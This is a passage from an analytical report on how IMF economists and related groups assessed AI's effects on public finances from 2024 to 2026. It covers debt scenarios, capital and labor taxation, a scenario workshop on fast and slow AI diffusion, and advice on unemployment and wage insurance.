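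Dynan and colleagues stay closer to present institutions and estimate what AI could do to the US budget over 30 years. The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over that time. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity growth is 1 percentage point a year higher than the CBO projects, many people permanently lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Debt is then lower than projected by 49 percent of GDP. If the same people received the extra income as a mix of wages and capital income, debt would be lower than projected by 94 percent of GDP. The results differ because they assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on the extra capital income and 25.9 percent on the mix.

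These estimates support the IMF authors' point that low taxes on capital are costly when profits take a larger share of income. They also show that growth can still improve the budget, though the improvement depends heavily on government spending growing more slowly than the economy. In a milder scenario, where faster growth benefits everyone proportionally, this slower spending growth accounts for 30 percentage points of the 39-point fall in the debt-to-GDP ratio. Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the gain could be illusory, because Congress has usually let much of federal spending keep pace with GDP.

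For the most disruptive scenario, they list higher capital taxes and public ownership of businesses as possible responses. The government could hold shares in a sovereign wealth fund or place them in individual accounts. Korinek and Lockwood see such holdings as insurance. If AI transforms the economy, the shares are likely to pay more just as labor taxes bring in less. If progress stalls, the returns stay modest. The government would have to buy the shares before it knew which would happen.

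## From 2025 to late 2026: planning for faster change

Dabla-Norris and de Mooij had urged governments to prepare for highly disruptive scenarios, but the main simulation behind their advice modeled AI-style automation in only half of one economy. Over the next two years, Dabla-Norris turned to cases in which AI spreads through most of the economy within a few years. Meanwhile, the IMF repeated parts of the 2024 advice, sometimes without citing it.

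### Press mentions of existential risk

On 24 January 2025 Dabla-Norris spoke at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the institution's work, in a session called *The Economics of AI: Jobs, Growth, and Existential Risk*. One of her slides had the heading "Existential risks posed by AI development have surged", but the chart under it showed press coverage. It plotted the share of articles in the Factiva news database that contained keywords about threats to human existence. That share was 350 times as high in 2023 as in 1989.

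An index like this can rise steeply even when few articles contain the keywords. If one article in a million contained them in 1989, 350 in a million did in 2023, which is still fewer than one in 2,000. An article that dismisses the danger also counts as much as one that warns of it.

A second index, also rising, measured the share of AI articles in which terms such as "unemployment" or "job loss" appeared near words such as "risk" or "threat". Both indexes are reasonable gauges of public worry. Her recommendations that day concerned taxes, benefits and training, not human survival.

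### The December 2025 workshop

In December 2025 the IMF held a workshop with the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which the economist Anton Korinek heads. The IMF streamed the first day to its staff. The IMF's program, *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Dabla-Norris as chair of the panel on society and governance, with Stephanie Bell of the Partnership on AI, Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Global AI Risks Initiative as speakers.

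In 2026 Dabla-Norris and Korinek wrote a post for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, *AI Futures: Planning for Transformative Scenarios before They Hit*. That April, under Dabla-Norris's guidance, Barhoumi and colleagues (eleven IMF staff members in all) published their workshop note, which extended the post's discussion. Like the 2024 paper, the note gives its authors' views, not the IMF's.

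Two of the ideas from the first day bear directly on public finances. One concerns government debt. Investors who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do investors who expect it to kill them. In either case real interest rates (rates after inflation) could rise years before AI raises output. The effect on debt follows from a standard formula, in which r is the real interest rate, g is real growth and the primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments:

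next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

A country with debt of 100 percent of GDP and no primary deficit keeps its debt ratio at 100 percent if r and g are both 2 percent. If r rises to 4 percent before growth improves, the ratio climbs to about 102 percent in a year, assuming the whole debt carries the new rate. In practice the increase would be slower, because governments pay the new rate only as they replace old bonds. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in current interest rates that markets expected extremely fast growth soon.

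The other idea is that "exposure" to AI can affect workers in different ways. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented research with David Autor showing that automation can push employment and wages in opposite directions. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job, which raised employment but held down wages. Proofreading software takes over the simple part of editing, and the remaining work requires more expertise, so it pays better but employs fewer people. Both occupations would count as exposed, but unemployment insurance helps an editor who loses a job, not a taxi driver whose pay stagnates.

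### Two speeds of diffusion

About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts took part in a closed scenario exercise on the second day. The outsiders came from institutions such as the Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind and the research organization RAND. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on the economic effects of advanced AI, helped design the exercise.

Everyone had to assume that AI would match human experts within five years and that by the early 2030s it would be able to do most cognitive and physical tasks, using robots for the physical ones. The organizers took this timeline, which is much faster than the median economic forecast, from the heads of leading AI companies. The shared assumption let the groups skip the argument over whether the technology would work and focus on how fast firms and countries would adopt it.

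In the first scenario, "baseline diffusion", adoption is slow and uneven. Many countries pass restrictive rules and protect existing jobs, firms struggle to use the new tools, and power and data centers are in short supply. In 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections, and firms that borrowed to build data centers get into financial trouble. In the second, "runaway diffusion", governments do little to slow AI down. AI works in finance, health care and education with minimal supervision, robots build more robots, and some companies have no employees.

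The word "baseline" can mislead, because even that scenario includes machines that could do most human work. Neither scenario includes slow technical progress, so the exercise cannot show which preparations would be wasted if AI stalled.

Six groups first discussed what would happen if policies stayed as they were, then how governments might respond. In the second session, they could assume any responses they thought "likely or important", so a reader cannot always tell from the results whether the participants were predicting a policy or recommending it.

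The groups expected young people to bear more of the job losses in the slower scenario. Licensing rules, unions and political influence would protect older workers, while less experienced people would be more likely to lose their jobs and some would stop looking for work. In 2024 Dabla-Norris had worried mainly about older workers who might struggle to learn new skills. Both concerns could be right, since an older worker may be less likely to lose a job but slower to find another.

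### How the fiscal advice changed

Barhoumi and colleagues still advise against "blunt" robot taxes, however fast AI spreads. This advice is harder to defend for the runaway scenario than it was for the milder case in 2024. In the 2024 simulation, switching from a wage tax to a temporary automation tax raised welfare when displaced workers found it very hard to change sectors, and in the runaway scenario many of them would have no sector to go to. It is still difficult to decide which software replaces workers, and that is a good reason for caution, but Barhoumi and colleagues do not weigh it against the earlier result. The word "blunt" may leave room for a narrower tax.

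The authors are less confident than Dabla-Norris and de Mooij were about corporate taxes. They expect higher rates to replace only part of the tax revenue lost from wages, because companies can move profits abroad and countries compete for them. The problem is worst for countries that import AI services.

The example country from earlier in this report, which taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, shows why. Suppose AI cuts the labor share of income from 60 to 30 percent, raising the capital share to 70 percent. Revenue falls from 26 to 23 percent of output, and a capital tax rate of a little over 24 percent would restore it. Now suppose that 20 of the 70 points of capital income go to foreign AI companies that the country cannot tax. Revenue falls to 19 percent of output, and the tax rate on the remaining capital income would have to rise to 34 percent to restore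 it. At that rate, the owners of that capital would have a much stronger reason to move it abroad.

The note therefore puts more weight on taxing individuals' capital income. A country can tax its residents' dividends and capital gains wherever the company is, if its tax authority can find the income. This works poorly where few residents own shares in AI companies, as is probably true in many of the countries that lose the most corporate tax.

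Revenue from capital also fluctuates more than revenue from wages. If investors lost faith in AI companies, as they do in the baseline scenario, a government that relied on taxing profits and capital gains would lose revenue just as it needed money for the unemployed. The authors do not discuss this risk of shifting taxes from labor to capital.

On the spending side, the 2024 package started with unemployment insurance and added social assistance for people it did not cover. Barhoumi and colleagues would loosen the link between benefits and employment, because when there are fewer jobs, fewer people can build the work record that insurance requires. They want payments that governments can expand quickly and target to vulnerable people without relying on payroll records. They would still help people change jobs and learn new skills.

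Basic income has become more prominent in the discussion, though only for extreme cases. Brollo and colleagues called it premature in 2024. According to the 2026 note, soaring social needs could pressure governments to consider something like it, but they may have little money to spare under runaway diffusion. In the example above, paying everyone a tenth of average output would cost 10 percent of output before any savings on other benefits. That is more than half of the 19 percent that the government still collects.

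The one new spending proposal comes from Barhoumi and colleagues, who suggest that governments might have to help small companies and state-owned enterprises adopt AI through shared infrastructure or publicly available models. The 2024 paper found little need for general public support of AI innovation, but its simulations did not include uneven adoption, which the new proposal addresses.

All of this is based on the participants' judgment. The note doesn't estimate the lost revenue, the cost of the benefits or the likelihood of either scenario. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, and the note doesn't report how many agreed with each view. The exercise is useful for finding weak points in a tax or benefit system, but it doesn't provide figures that a finance ministry could use in a budget.

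That September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) supplied some of the missing numbers in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. They use assumptions about AI's abilities to calculate paths for output, wages, the labor share and unemployment up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and barely raises unemployment. The model's results also depend on its assumptions, but other economists can change those assumptions and see how the results change.

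### Similar proposals outside the IMF

By mid-2026 other organizations were making similar proposals, though they may not have taken them from Dabla-Norris. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) recommends wage insurance, larger unemployment benefits in bad times, and tax reform as payroll revenue shrinks. It does not cite the 2024 blog post or paper, but it lists Gopinath's speech *Crisis Amplifier* as a source on job losses in recessions. Gopinath previewed some of the 2024 paper's findings in that speech, so the roadmap is at least indirectly linked to the paper.

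The article also gives evidence for wage insurance that the 2024 simulations lacked. The US wage insurance program for people who lost jobs to imports raised their probability of employment by an estimated 8 to 17 percent. It largely paid for itself, because participants paid more tax and drew fewer benefits. Those workers were leaving industries hurt by trade while other employers were hiring, so the result may not hold if AI reduces hiring in many industries at once.

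The scenario method spread through people and organizations that had been at the IMF workshop. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, where Bell works, and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations to Washington. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how they mapped two very different futures and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 whichever one came about. Starting from actions common to both futures is a way to plan without probabilities, which the IMF exercise did not provide.

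### The message to EU finance ministers

The IMF used the 2024 paper in *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a background note for the informal meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin on 18 and 19 September 2026. The note cites Brollo and colleagues, but not the blog post, and reproduces their chart of the economies whose corporate taxes most favor software, hardware and intellectual property over buildings.

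According to the IMF's note, Brollo and colleagues found in their 2024 paper that tax systems can influence whether firms use AI to help workers or replace them. That claim goes further than the chart, which compares tax rates on different assets, mostly in 2022. Brollo and colleagues did not observe the kinds of AI that firms chose.

The tax advice is also milder than in 2024. The IMF asked ministers to correct distortions between the taxation of capital and labor "without unduly discouraging innovation", but did not ask them to raise taxes on capital income. In the note, it also recommended retraining and modernized unemployment insurance, and urged governments to remain "agile", as Dabla-Norris and de Mooij had. The IMF cited no source for these points, and economists outside her group have long recommended the same policies, so the similarity is weak evidence of her influence.

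The ministers' note does not mention the December 2025 scenario exercise. The IMF told ministers to expect AI to raise European productivity by around 1 percent in total over five years, though it acknowledged great uncertainty. Anyone planning a budget around that figure would make few of the preparations that the runaway scenario calls for. Reuters' report on the note, *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026), covered productivity, electricity and Europe's dependence on foreign technology, but not the tax advice.

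### Georgieva on jobs and the tax base

As the IMF's managing director, Georgieva gave the subject far more publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that she said in January 2026 that AI was "like a tsunami hitting the labor market" for people looking for their first job, because it was taking over the tasks that beginners usually do. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October, she called it "a slow-moving tsunami". The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reported her warning that AI could tilt the economy toward capital and away from labor, affecting taxes as well as jobs.

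Three days later, in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) asked governments to reexamine their medium-term budget plans because AI could "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". She recommended unemployment insurance, training, and tax systems that neither favor nor impede automation too much. These recommendations are close to those in the 2024 blog post, but she did not cite it or the paper behind it. She cited the January 2024 study by Cazzaniga and colleagues for the share of jobs exposed to AI.

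She gave mixed evidence on the labor market. She wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, but she also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI, while demand for people who can use AI had grown. Both findings can be true, because employers can hire fewer people in some occupations without laying anyone off, and other employers can hire the people they turn away. Total employment then looks stable while new graduates find fewer openings in the fields they trained for.

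Employment figures are also a poor guide to what AI can do, because companies take time to change how they work. Participants at the December workshop heard that the price of using some leading models had fallen by more than 99 percent, and they blamed slow adoption largely on regulation, habit and lack of trust. Georgieva expected work to change faster, but she estimated AI's effect on growth at only about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That is close to the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues and far from what the IMF's workshop had imagined.

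On 16 October she sounded surer about employment than she had a day earlier, when she wrote that it was too early to predict the toll on jobs. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, quotes her as saying that "the net impact is positive". She said that about 10 percent of jobs might be new or transformed and that repetitive work would disappear. People who profit from the AI boom would spend money on services, which would create more jobs, though often badly paid ones. She gave the example of young people who would once have gone into routine professional work and now serve coffee.

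The 2024 package does little for a graduate in that position. Unemployment insurance usually requires a record of contributions, and it stops when someone takes a job, even a poor one. Wage insurance requires an earlier, higher wage, which someone in a first job has never had. That leaves training, which some experts at the workshop trusted least. The government also collects less income tax from a barista than it would have from an accountant.
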